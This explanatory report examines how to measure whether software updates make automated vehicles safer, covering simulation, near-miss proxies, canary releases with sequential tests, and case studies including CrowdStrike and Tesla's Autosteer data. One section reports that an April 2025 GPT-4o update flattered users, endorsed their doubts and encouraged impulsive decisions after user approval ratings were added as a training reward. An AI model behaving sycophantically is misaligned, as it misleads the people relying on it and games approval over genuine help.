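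*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer can check a simulator by running comparable scenarios in simulation and on the road, then comparing the failure rates. In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.3%). The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the data give only 83%. After improvements to the simulator, the assessor reaches 95% and runs 50,000 simulated scenarios, which give a rate of 2.8% with very little sampling error.

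Allowing for the two-percentage-point tolerance, the 90% confidence range for the rate on the road is 0.7% to 5.0%. The original 500 road scenarios alone would give a narrower range, 2.1% to 4.7%. The simulation therefore adds nothing to the estimate unless the assessor can justify a smaller tolerance, which would take more road testing.

Comparing two versions is easier than estimating a rate, because a simulator error that affects both versions equally cancels out. The error won't cancel if the update changes how the software uses the data that the simulator gets wrong. For example, a release that relies more on cameras could do worse than the old version in a simulator with poor images but better on the road.

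### What a scenario set leaves out

Even a perfect simulator tests only the scenarios that engineers give it. Zhao and colleagues argue that finding more bugs this way does not by itself show how much risk remains. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal use. One bug that causes a failure every five years causes as many failures as a thousand of these. Fixing many bugs may therefore improve safety very little.

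Covering every category of scenario doesn't settle the matter either. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so any division into categories is partly arbitrary, and the percentage covered does not translate into a crash rate. To estimate risk, an assessor needs to know how often the software fails in each category and how often the fleet meets that category on the road:

failure rate per scenario = Σ (share of driving in category i) × (failure rate in category i)

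These shares are hard to estimate, and they change with new roads and roadworks. They can also reverse the result of a comparison. In the earlier example, the new version failed 15 scenarios that the old one passed, and passed five that the old one failed. If each of those five situations is four times as common on the road as each of the 15, the new version will fail less often than the old one.

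Zhao and colleagues also show that chosen scenarios are not always better than random driving at finding faults. Suppose engineers divide their tests equally among 100 categories, and a fault affects only one of them. They will test that category ten times as often as random driving would if it makes up 0.1% of driving, but only one-twentieth as often if it makes up 20%. Their mathematical model assumes that every repair removes a fault without adding another, so it cannot predict how often an update will cause a regression.

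Scenario sets work best for catching known faults that might return. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn one simulated failure into many tests. The software identifies the cause of the failure, such as two vehicles with conflicting routes, and a language model suggests changes to the weather, routes and road users that should preserve that cause. Engineers can then check whether a later release still has the underlying fault, not just whether it passes the original test.

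Simulation and replayed drives will not reveal a fault that arises in a situation nobody recorded or imagined. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, passed the company's checks before Waymo cars began driving past stopped school buses.

### How Waymo uses these tests to approve a release

Waymo applies its twelve approval criteria to any software update it considers relevant to safety. Favarò and colleagues describe the methods behind these criteria.

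To test collision avoidance, engineers simulate conflicts and compare the software with a model of a sober, attentive human driver. Each scenario counts for or against the release, depending on whether the software does better or worse than the model at avoiding a collision or limiting injuries. Each group of scenarios has its own pass mark, which applies to the group as a whole, so better results in some scenarios can make up for a new failure in another.

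Waymo predicts the collision rate at each level of severity by combining real collisions and near collisions from testing and past service with simulations of what could have happened. Engineers turn traffic law into testable requirements and set pass marks for groups of scenarios. For certain priority behaviours, which Favarò and colleagues do not list, the engineers also estimate how often the software breaks a rule per mile or obeys it per encounter.

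Waymo also tries to judge how many dangerous situations its engineers haven't thought of. One indicator is how often they still discover new kinds of scenario with a high potential for injury. A falling rate may mean that few are left, but it could also mean that the engineers keep searching in the same places.

The predicted collision rate is the only criterion that explicitly calls for a comparison with earlier releases. Reviewers judge the others against fixed targets or human benchmarks, or by whether engineers have finished a process. A release could therefore obey traffic rules less reliably than its predecessor and still meet the target. Reviewers also receive what Waymo calls a "hillclimbing report", which compares releases on measures that engineers can calculate often, but it is not one of the formal criteria. Its measures are chosen to confirm that a change had the intended effect,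 so they may miss side effects elsewhere.

No single criterion automatically decides the outcome, although Favarò and colleagues say single events have blocked releases or restricted ones already in service. Kusano and colleagues note that a developer can only predict an update's performance before releasing it. Waymo says it checks these predictions on the road, but outsiders cannot check them without crash results for each release.

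### Near misses and hard braking

Near misses are the best-known proxy for crashes. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses records of 68 crashes and 760 near crashes, about 11 near crashes per crash, from a US study that followed 100 cars over two million miles. If Waymo's fleet had 11 near misses for every injury crash, and a bad release doubled both, Waymo could detect the increase in nine days by counting near misses, instead of the 14 weeks it would need by counting injury crashes.

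However, the ratio of near crashes to crashes depends heavily on how they are defined. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near crashes from SHRP 2, a study of 3,545 drivers, which is only 1.6 near crashes per crash. Researchers in that study counted any contact as a crash, and any time a tyre left the road.

Definitions of a near crash differ just as much. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists several, including one that combines braking of 1.5 metres per second squared with a modest sideways acceleration, which many ordinary manoeuvres would meet. Collision counts also depend on the definition. When Kusano and colleagues left out impacts that changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, Waymo's count fell by about half. A comparison between releases is valid only if the same definition is used for each.

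Researchers have had some success predicting crashes from hard braking. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared braking data from cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on roughly 165,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. Stretches with more hard braking had more crashes, even after adjustment for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps. The relationship was statistically significant in both states but far stronger in Virginia (coefficient 0.23) than in California (0.02). If these coefficients are based on natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking would have a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia and 1% higher in California. A developer using hard braking to predict crashes would need to know which figure applied to its fleet.

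Others have found closer links in narrower settings. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a 2021 study of eight junctions with traffic lights over 4.5 years, which found that hard braking, especially more than 400 feet before the stop line, was strongly correlated with rear-end crashes. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a driver who brakes hard is trying to avoid that kind of crash.

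Both studies compared places. They show that drivers brake hard where roads are dangerous, which helps find bad junctions, but not that a software version with more hard braking will crash more often on the same roads. Li and colleagues cite two conditions for a valid proxy that other researchers had proposed for studies of distracted driving. The proxy and the crash should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Hard braking fails the first condition if an automated car brakes for shadows but its serious crashes come from pedestrians it doesn't detect.

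Some researchers try to estimate crash risk from how close the near misses were. One common measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains that a count of near misses does not by itself give the probability of a crash, and describes using extreme value theory to extrapolate from near misses to collisions. Suppose a fleet has 100 encounters per million miles with a time to collision below one second, and ten below half a second. If the number keeps falling tenfold for each half second, the estimate is one collision per million miles. Anis and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this method in 2025 to data from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

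The extrapolation assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a car that tends to brake slightly late. But if a release sometimes fails to detect an object at all, the car may hit it at full speed without a series of increasingly close near misses beforehand.

Traffic violations avoid some of these difficulties because they matter even if they never lead to a crash. A car that passes a school bus that has its stop arm out has broken the law and put children at risk. The violation rate is less useful as a measure of overall risk, because a release could halve violations by making cars stop more precisely at empty junctions at night and still prevent almost no injuries.

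### Interventions by human drivers

During road tests, a trained driver can take over from the software. California has required companies to report these disengagements and their causes each year, so outside researchers have often used them to measure progress.

Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, analysed reports on Waymo's test cars in San Francisco. In one group of cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021, takeovers that Waymo attributed to software became more frequent at first, then significantly less frequent after about six months. Takeovers due to perception errors, such as failing to detect an object correctly, did not show the same improvement.

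Jäger and colleagues did not know which software version each car was running and assumed that all the cars in the group had the same version and received updates together. The reports therefore cannot show whether better software caused the fall, which release helped, or whether one release made things worse before another corrected it.

Even with version numbers, the number of disengagements depends on people as well as software. A company that tells its drivers to take over earlier will have more disengagements and perhaps fewer crashes. One that moves its tests from quiet suburbs to a city centre will probably also have more disengagements, even if the software hasn't changed. To judge whether a takeover prevented a crash, engineers can simulate the next few seconds without it, but the answer then depends on how the simulated traffic reacts. Driverless fleets have nobody at the wheel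 to take over, so disengagements can't serve as a proxy for their safety.

### Finding events in driving logs

A fleet that drives millions of miles a week produces far more recordings than people can watch. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023) describes Waymo's method, which begins with algorithms that search the logs for possible events. Engineers set the algorithms to miss as few events as possible, which also produces many false positives. A first tier of reviewers rejects the obvious false positives and passes the rest to more experienced colleagues. After one or more further rounds, the last tier decides which events are real.

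Reviewers often examine only a random sample at each tier, and Waymo needs estimates before they have finished. To estimate the total, analysts divide the number of confirmed events by the proportion reviewed at each stage. Suppose the algorithms flag 1,000 possible near misses in a million miles:

| Tier | Candidates waiting | Reviewed | Passed on or confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
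| 2 | 50 | 25 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Reviewers examined a fifth of the candidates in the first tier, half in the second and all in the third, so each confirmed event represents ten. The estimate is 40 near misses per million miles, but it is based on only four confirmed events, so its 95% interval runs from about 11 to 102. If reviewers had examined every candidate and found 40, the interval would be 29 to 54. With partial review, even a doubling between two releases would be easy to miss.

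The usual formulas can make the estimate look more certain than it is. In Waymo's simulations of rare events, intervals that should have contained the true rate 90% of the time contained it as little as 60% of the time when reviewers had sampled few candidates. A more cautious method's intervals contained it 97% of the time but were up to three times as wide. Small samples are a practical problem because the most important kinds of event often have fewer than five or ten examples. Waymo can narrow the interval by having people review more candidates, particularly in the categories most likely to contain real events.

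The calculation also assumes that the algorithms find every event and that the final reviewers are always right. Missed events make the estimate too low, and reviewing more of the flagged candidates will not reveal them. If the algorithms rely on the car's own record of what was around it, an update can increase the number of missed events. A release that fails to detect some cyclists may leave no record of passing them too closely, so its measured near-miss rate could fall as it becomes more dangerous. Engineers can guard against this by running the same separate detection software on the raw sensor data from both versions.

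### When an update changes the proxy but not the risk

An update can also affect a proxy by changing how the car drives. Suppose an analyst counts any braking above 4 metres per second squared as hard. The old version typically brakes at 4.2 in a certain situation, and engineers reduce this to 3.8 for passengers' comfort. The count of hard braking in that situation falls almost to zero, although the car now needs about two metres more to stop from 30 mph. An analyst who compared the full range of braking would see that it had shifted only slightly.

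For near misses, the problem is that their number is only part of the risk:

crashes = near misses × share of near misses that become crashes

Suppose an old version has 1,000 near misses and 1% become crashes, for a total of ten crashes. A new version might keep a greater distance in ordinary traffic and have only 700 near misses, but respond more slowly to unexpected events, so that 2% become crashes, for a total of 14. Near misses would have fallen by 30% while crashes rose by 40%. A proxy that predicted crashes well for earlier releases can therefore fail for the next one.

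A developer could test near misses as a proxy for crashes by checking whether past releases with more near misses also had more crashes. But few releases have enough injury crashes for this. Minor collisions are more common and could provide a partial check, though their causes may differ from those of serious crashes. Reviewers can also watch recordings of near misses from the old and new versions and judge whether the new version causes dangerous situations that the old one avoided.

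## Staged releases as controlled experiments

In a canary release, a developer sends new software to a small part of the fleet, compares it with the old version over the same days, and withdraws it if it does worse. If the developer picks those cars at random, the release is a controlled experiment, and a difference in crashes too large to be due to chance is good evidence that the software caused it. The difficulty is recording enough crashes before the experiment ends.

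### How a canary release works

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix tests new versions of its apps. A small share of users takes part, and they are randomly assigned either the release candidate or a copy of the existing version. A robotaxi operator could do the same by randomly selecting 5% of the cars at each depot.

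Random assignment ensures that the two groups differ only by chance in everything except the software, including things nobody thought to record. Running both versions at the same time keeps changing conditions from distorting the comparison. If the first snow triples the crash rate of every car, a developer who compares this week with last week will blame the release. In a concurrent comparison, both groups drive through the same snow, so the ratio between their crash rates stays the same unless the new version handles snow worse than the old one, in which case the ratio rises. A canary that runs only in July provides no evidence about how the new version handles snow.

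The developer also needs a rule, written beforehand, for when to stop. Sanghi describes "health gates" for cars, which are limits that certain measurements must stay within before the update goes to the next group. One example requires that the software's slowest processing cycles stay within their time limit and that it restart no more often than before. These gates work well for detecting software that runs too slowly, because every car produces such measurements continuously. They would not have stopped a release that ran smoothly but failed to stop for school buses.

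Finally, the developer must be able to restore the old version. In a car, this can involve several computers whose software has to match, so Sanghi recommends practising the rollback in advance. Sometimes a corrective update is better than a rollback.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Engineers don't want to wait for a fixed date to look at the results, because passengers are riding with the new software in the meantime. But an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if they use it once. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced looks at accumulating data and about 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks keeps growing.

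Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests at the 5% level raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100. A sequential test, which stays valid under repeated checking, raised none. The increase in false alarms isn't always this large. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) reports a simulation in which repeated use of an ordinary test gave 654 false alarms in 10,000 runs, while its sequential test gave 37.

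Some companies instead check the results a limited number of times. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains the company's preference for group sequential tests, which spread the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm over a series of checks. Spotify bases the choice on whether data arrive in batches and whether the experimenter can estimate the maximum sample size. An operator that reviews its crashes once a week could use such a test, but one that wants to react to each crash needs a test that allows continuous checking.

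### A test that allows continuous checking

Lindon and Malek's test uses only the order in which events occur on the two versions. Suppose each version drives half the miles. If they are equally safe, each crash is equally likely to involve either version, regardless of which versions crashed before. Any particular sequence of n crashes then has probability (1/2)^n.

The alternative is that the coin is biased by an unknown amount. With a uniform prior, which treats every possible bias as equally likely beforehand, the average probability of the same sequence is x! y! / (n + 1)!. The evidence against equal safety is the second probability divided by the first:

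evidence = 2^n × x! × y! / (n + 1)!

It starts at 1 before any crashes, and an alarm sounds if it ever reaches 20. Some examples:

| Crashes on new version | Crashes on old version | Evidence | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.6 | No |
| 7 | 0 | 16 | No |
| 8 | 0 | 28 | Yes |
| 11 | 1 | 26 | Yes |
| 60 | 30 | 20.2 | Yes |

If every crash happens on the new version, the alarm goes off after eight crashes. An ordinary two-sided test used once would need six, and the alarm needs more because it can be checked after every crash. The formula treats both versions the same way, so eight crashes in a row on the old version would also set off the alarm, which would then mean that the new version is safer.

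The threshold of 20 limits false alarms to 5% because, if the versions are equally safe, the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. After six crashes on the new version and three on the old, another crash on the new version multiplies the evidence by 14/11, and one on the old version multiplies it by 8/11. Equally safe versions are equally likely to crash next, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. A gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long they play. A threshold of 100 limits false alarms to 1%.

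A changing crash rate doesn't invalidate the calculation. Lindon and Malek illustrate this with an example from the statistician Abraham Wald, in which two guns are fired at a target at the same moment in gusty wind. The wind changes the chance of a hit from shot to shot, but it affects both guns equally, so the one with more hits is still probably the better gun. Similarly, if rain doubles the crash rate of both versions, crashes arrive faster, but each crash is still equally likely to come from either version.

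For an unequal split, let s be the new version's share of the miles. The formula becomes

evidence = x! × y! / ((n + 1)! × s^x × (1 − s)^y)

With a 5% canary, two crashes are enough for an alarm if both happen on the canary before the rest of the fleet has any. The evidence is then 133, because two equally safe versions would produce that start only once in 400 times. If the canary's 5% of cars drive 8% of the miles, perhaps because the dispatcher gives newly updated cars longer trips, the canary will seem more dangerous than it is unless the calculation uses 8%.

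Lindon and Malek use the same test to check the experiment itself, by comparing the number of users in each group with the number that random assignment should have produced. They cite an experiment in which data processing had removed users from the new version's group, with a probability that depended on their results. A fleet could have the same problem if cars that crash while running the new software fail to upload their logs.

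Like the Poisson model, the test assumes that crashes are independent, so it would overstate the evidence if several canary cars crashed on the same flooded street.

### Why Netflix needed only seconds

In one of Netflix's canary tests, a fault in the new version stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. Lindon and colleagues detected it in 11.08 seconds, at a 1% error rate. In another test, they took about 65 seconds to detect a small increase in how long videos took to start. Netflix's earlier method, which used statistical tests designed to be run only once, would have taken 30 minutes or more.

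The playback fault was detected by counting successful video starts, which the app reports. These reports came in more slowly from users with the new version. Counting successes makes sense because a device with a serious fault may not be able to report it. A robotaxi operator could count completed trips for the same reason.

Lindon and colleagues got the 11-second result by comparing the time gaps between successive reports, not by using the formula above. Their method requires the typical gap to stay the same throughout the test, which is reasonable over a few seconds but not over months. For slower data, they suggest the test based on counts. Lindon and Malek report that the count test took less than a second to find a fault affecting about 60% of devices at a large streaming company.

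Netflix continued this work in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024), which develops intervals for each version's average event rate that remain valid at every moment. Engineers can use these intervals to judge whether the versions differ and by how much. Lindon and Kallus apply the method to customer support calls and reports of software crashes, which are still far more common than car crashes.

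### How long a robotaxi canary would take

A robotaxi operator could use the same test but would have far fewer events. In a fleet with Waymo's mid-2026 mileage and injury-crash rate, a 5% canary drives 195,000 miles a week. If the new software is no worse, the canary will have one injury crash about every eight weeks.

The table shows when the evidence would reach 20 if crashes were split between the versions exactly as their true rates imply. In practice, the alarm has a roughly even chance of sounding by then.

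| True rise in the injury-crash rate | Half the fleet on the new version | 5% of the fleet on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 12 crashes, 6 days | 10 crashes, 18 days |
| Doubling | 90 crashes, 23 weeks | 360 crashes, 2.5 years |
| 50% | 280 crashes, 20 months | 1,400 crashes, 10 years |

The crash counts cover both versions. Only about 35 of the 360 crashes in the middle row happen on the canary, and most of the test is spent waiting for them. The small canary does protect passengers, since the doubled rate would have caused about 17 extra crashes by the time of the alarm, compared with 30 if half the fleet had the new version. But no operator will keep a release in testing for the two and a half years this takes.

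A developer can speed up the test by giving up some generality. The uniform prior spreads its weight over every possible change, including enormous ones. Lindon and Malek suggest concentrating the prior on small changes if engineers expect those. At the extreme, the developer could put all the weight on a doubling. Lindon and Kallus prove that a test against any single alternative also keeps its false-alarm guarantee. Even so, with a 5% canary, this test would take well over a year on average to detect a doubling.

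Real rollouts are much shorter. Waymo's November 2024 release took seven weeks, and its urgent correction a year later took twelve days. A canary held at 5% for seven weeks would have about one injury crash, or two if the new software had doubled the rate, and those counts are too close to distinguish statistically. Even if near misses were also counted, at 11 for every injury crash, detecting a doubling of both rates would take about 12 weeks.

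Canaries are much better at finding behaviour that a release breaks outright. Suppose the canary cars meet 100 stopped school buses a week and illegally pass two of them, while cars on the old version never do. The second violation triggers the alarm, probably within about a week. This works only if the developer detects and counts such violations in both groups; otherwise, the release will get through the canary stage.

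Engineers can also learn from a single crash by simulating the same situation with the old version to see whether it would have avoided the collision. The result depends on the simulator, but it can justify stopping a release years before the crash rate would.

### What goes wrong in real fleets

Companies often choose the first cars to update by city, so that support staff are nearby. This invalidates the comparison between versions unless some cars in that city still run the old one. Waymo's crash rates differ enough between cities that software tested in Austin would look 40% safer than identical software tested in Los Angeles.

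Randomly choosing which cities get the new version is of limited help when there are only a few cities. If two of five cities get it, there are only ten possible choices. A random draw would pick the two most dangerous cities one time in ten, so even that result couldn't be statistically significant at the 5% level. Having thousands of cars in each city doesn't solve this problem. Analysts can improve the comparison by using each city's earlier record, as they do in staggered rollouts without randomisation, but they then need assumptions about how the cities would have changed without the update.

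Owners of private cars who install an update early may differ from the rest, which would bias a comparison between the two. The carmaker can avoid this by offering the update to randomly chosen owners, then comparing everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't. The measured effect is smaller if some owners who are offered the update don't install it. If only 60% of them install a version that doubles their crash rate, the rate for the whole group rises by 60%, which takes much longer to detect than a doubling.

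Cars also give experimenters less control than phones or websites. *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software (2021)* points out that people can drive anywhere at any time, and that the groups in an A/B experiment (a randomised comparison of two versions) are difficult to change if cars must visit a workshop for each update. A single car can have software on hundreds of separate control units, much of it from suppliers with their own release schedules.

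Small fleets have a further problem, because a random draw can easily put most of the long-distance drivers in one group. Liu, Mattos and colleagues (2021), in *Size matters?*, tried to solve this for 28 cars that a carmaker had leased to its employees in western Sweden. Their method uses data from before the experiment:

1. Choose features that are likely to affect the result, such as how people drive.
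2. Split the cars at random into two equal groups.
3. Pair each car in one group with a similar car in the other, and add up the remaining differences.
4. Repeat with new random splits and keep the one with the smallest total. For this fleet, more than about 500 repetitions brought little improvement.

Matching can balance only the features that the carmaker recorded, and even better matching can't make up for a lack of crashes. Liu and colleagues wanted to test energy-saving software, and every trip produces data on energy use. Their 28 cars made over 13,000 trips and drove 205,000 kilometres in 20 weeks, but at Waymo's rate, that distance would produce an average of fewer than 0.1 injury crashes.

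The two groups also share the same roads. If a canary car stops in a junction for no reason, a car running the old version may hit something while going around it, and the crash is then wrongly counted against the old version. Both versions may also depend on the same remote staff. If canary cars request help twice as often, cars on the old version also wait longer, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

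Some problems appear only when most of the fleet has the new software. One hesitant car in 20 might cause a few short delays, but a whole fleet of them could block a street. Putting every car in one district on the new version would reveal this, but the developer would then have to compare districts, which has the same difficulties as comparing cities.

### CrowdStrike: an update without a canary

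CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file of new rules for detecting attacks, and Windows computers that loaded the file began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

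CrowdStrike already used staged releases for its main program. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules skipped these stages because CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data and wanted to respond quickly to new attacks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The rules could refer to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. When a new rule required a specific value, the program tried to read the missing input and the computer crashed.

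Tests before release missed the mismatch because they also accepted any value for the missing input, and the tool that checked new rules assumed that all 21 inputs existed. CrowdStrike had released four earlier sets of rules of this type without trouble, and it cites them among its reasons for trusting the new ones. But none of the earlier sets used that input, so their success was not evidence that rules using it would work.

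Even a crude canary release would probably have caught this. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1,000 computers and waited a few minutes, many would have crashed while similar computers without the file kept working. Its monitoring would have had to detect computers that had stopped responding, since a crashed computer can't be relied on to report its own failure.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online. A carmaker would face a similar problem if an update disabled the system that receives updates.

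CrowdStrike has since introduced staged deployment for detection rules. Each set of rules goes to progressively larger groups, with a waiting period at every stage, and customers have more control over when they receive it.

### GPT-4o: a trial with the wrong measures

OpenAI ran a trial before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version passed review.

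OpenAI first ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experts also spent time talking to the model. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

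Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training the updated model. It says that this may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial therefore judged the model partly by the same kind of rating that its training had rewarded. A larger trial would not have solved this problem, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. A robotaxi trial based on passenger ratings and journey times could similarly favour a car that doesn't stop for school buses.

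The rollout was too fast to serve as another safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday the company could see the problem from early use and user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

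OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback. They may well notice problems that no existing measure covers, but they are not a random sample, so their reports can't show how common a problem will be among other users.

### Several changes at once

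In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, which overlapped. These made the tool less useful rather than dangerous, but overlapping changes that caused physical harm would be just as hard to tell apart.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users noticed the difference, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a second change, meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison,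 2026) recounts that a bug cleared the reasoning at every later turn in the session, which made the model seem forgetful. The third change, an instruction to give shorter answers, worsened the code that Claude Code wrote. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

Tessl (2026), which makes AI coding tools, quotes Anthropic's explanation that each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". A before-and-after chart for all users would have mixed the effects of the three changes.

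Developers can separate such effects by assigning each change to users at random, independently of the other changes. With two changes, a quarter of users would get both, a quarter neither, and the rest just one. This would also show whether changes that are harmless separately cause harm together, which OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o. Carmakers would find this harder, because each combination is a different version that needs its own safety approval, and dividing the fleet into more groups leaves fewer crashes in each.

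## Before-and-after comparisons of a whole fleet

Once every car has the new version, an analyst can only compare the fleet's record before the update with its record afterwards. The fleet may have driven on different roads in the two periods.

Suppose a fleet drives almost entirely in cities on the old version, and starts using freeways around the time of the update:

| | City | Freeway | All roads |
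|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 27 events in 9 million miles (3.0 per million) | 1 event in 1 million miles (1.0) | 28 events in 10 million miles (2.8) |
| New version | 18 events in 5 million miles (3.6) | 6 events in 5 million miles (1.2) | 24 events in 10 million miles (2.4) |

The new version's event rate is 20% higher on both kinds of road, yet the overall rate falls by 14% because the share of miles driven on freeways, where events are a third as frequent, rose from 10% to 50%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

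A change in road mix can just as easily make unchanged software look less safe. If the old version had driven half its miles on freeways, its crash rate would have been 2.0. Cutting the freeway share back to 10% would raise the rate to 2.8, a 40% increase. Waymo has started and stopped driving on freeways, which could have moved its overall crash rate in both directions for this reason alone.

### The Autosteer dispute

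In May 2016 a man using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, died in Florida when his car hit a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect. In its closing report, NHTSA (2017) also compared crash rates before and after cars received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Using Tesla's data on 43,781 cars, it counted crashes in which an airbag deployed and found that the rate "dropped by almost 40 percent" after installation, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles according to Electrek.

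NHTSA did not publish the numbers of crashes and miles behind these rates. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics company in Maryland, asked for them in February 2017, sued that June and received them in November 2018. It published its findings in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

NHTSA correctly calculated from the spreadsheet that the rate of airbag crashes fell by 39%, from 86 in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer to 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards. But the mileage data were unreliable. NHTSA had asked for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer, but Tesla apparently supplied the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. For most cars, these readings were far apart or at least one was missing.

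| Mileage readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes and miles before | Airbag crashes and miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present and identical | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Both present, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |

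The other 135 cars hardly affect the result. In the last two rows, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer but no miles before it, which made the earlier rate too high. In the second row, NHTSA left out about 58 million miles that the cars drove between the two readings, some before installation and some after. The omission also inflated the earlier rate more than the later one, because the cars had far fewer recorded miles before installation.

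Only the first row has complete mileage. Among those cars, the rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, an increase of 59%.

The result depends heavily on assumptions about when the missing miles were driven. If the 14,595 cars in the first two rows drove all their missing miles after installation, their crash rate fell by 41%. If they drove half before and half after, it rose by 4%, and if they drove them all before, it rose by 70%. Adding more cars with the same kind of records would not resolve this uncertainty. NHTSA's totals give a 95% interval of a 21% to 52% fall, but that interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for chance and not for missing data.

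The 59% rise is not a reliable estimate of Autosteer's effect either. It comes from 13% of the cars, and its uncertainty interval, which accounts only for chance, is 4% to 143%. Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a model that adjusted for each car's mileage, and estimated that the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after Autosteer was installed. But the model implied that cars driven further were less likely to crash. The company acknowledged that this might mean the data were inaccurate, or that cars had been driven less because they were off the road for repairs.

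The data also exclude cars destroyed in a crash before Autosteer was available, because they never received it, but include cars destroyed after installation. This could make the crash rate appear to rise even if Autosteer had no effect. Of the 86 cars with an airbag crash before installation, 83 were still on the road afterwards. That is surprisingly many for such serious crashes, which suggests that other crashed cars are missing from the data.

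Even with perfect records, NHTSA could not have isolated the effect of Autosteer. Tesla had already switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings on these cars, so some of the miles before Autosteer lacked those features, while all the miles after it had them. The 14,791 cars in the last row apparently came with Autosteer, so NHTSA was partly comparing different cars and owners. It also counted every mile after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot.

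NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the company's report. According to the report, the agency had already begun calling its own analysis "cursory" in 2018. The data don't show that the update caused either a 40% fall or a 59% rise.

### Autopilot and easier roads

From 2018, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for cars on Autopilot and for cars driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. Over 11 quarters, Autopilot's rate was 43% lower on average. Goodall estimated how much of this difference arose because the two groups drove on different roads. Tesla's figures compare two ways of driving rather than two releases, but a difference in road mix can distort either comparison.

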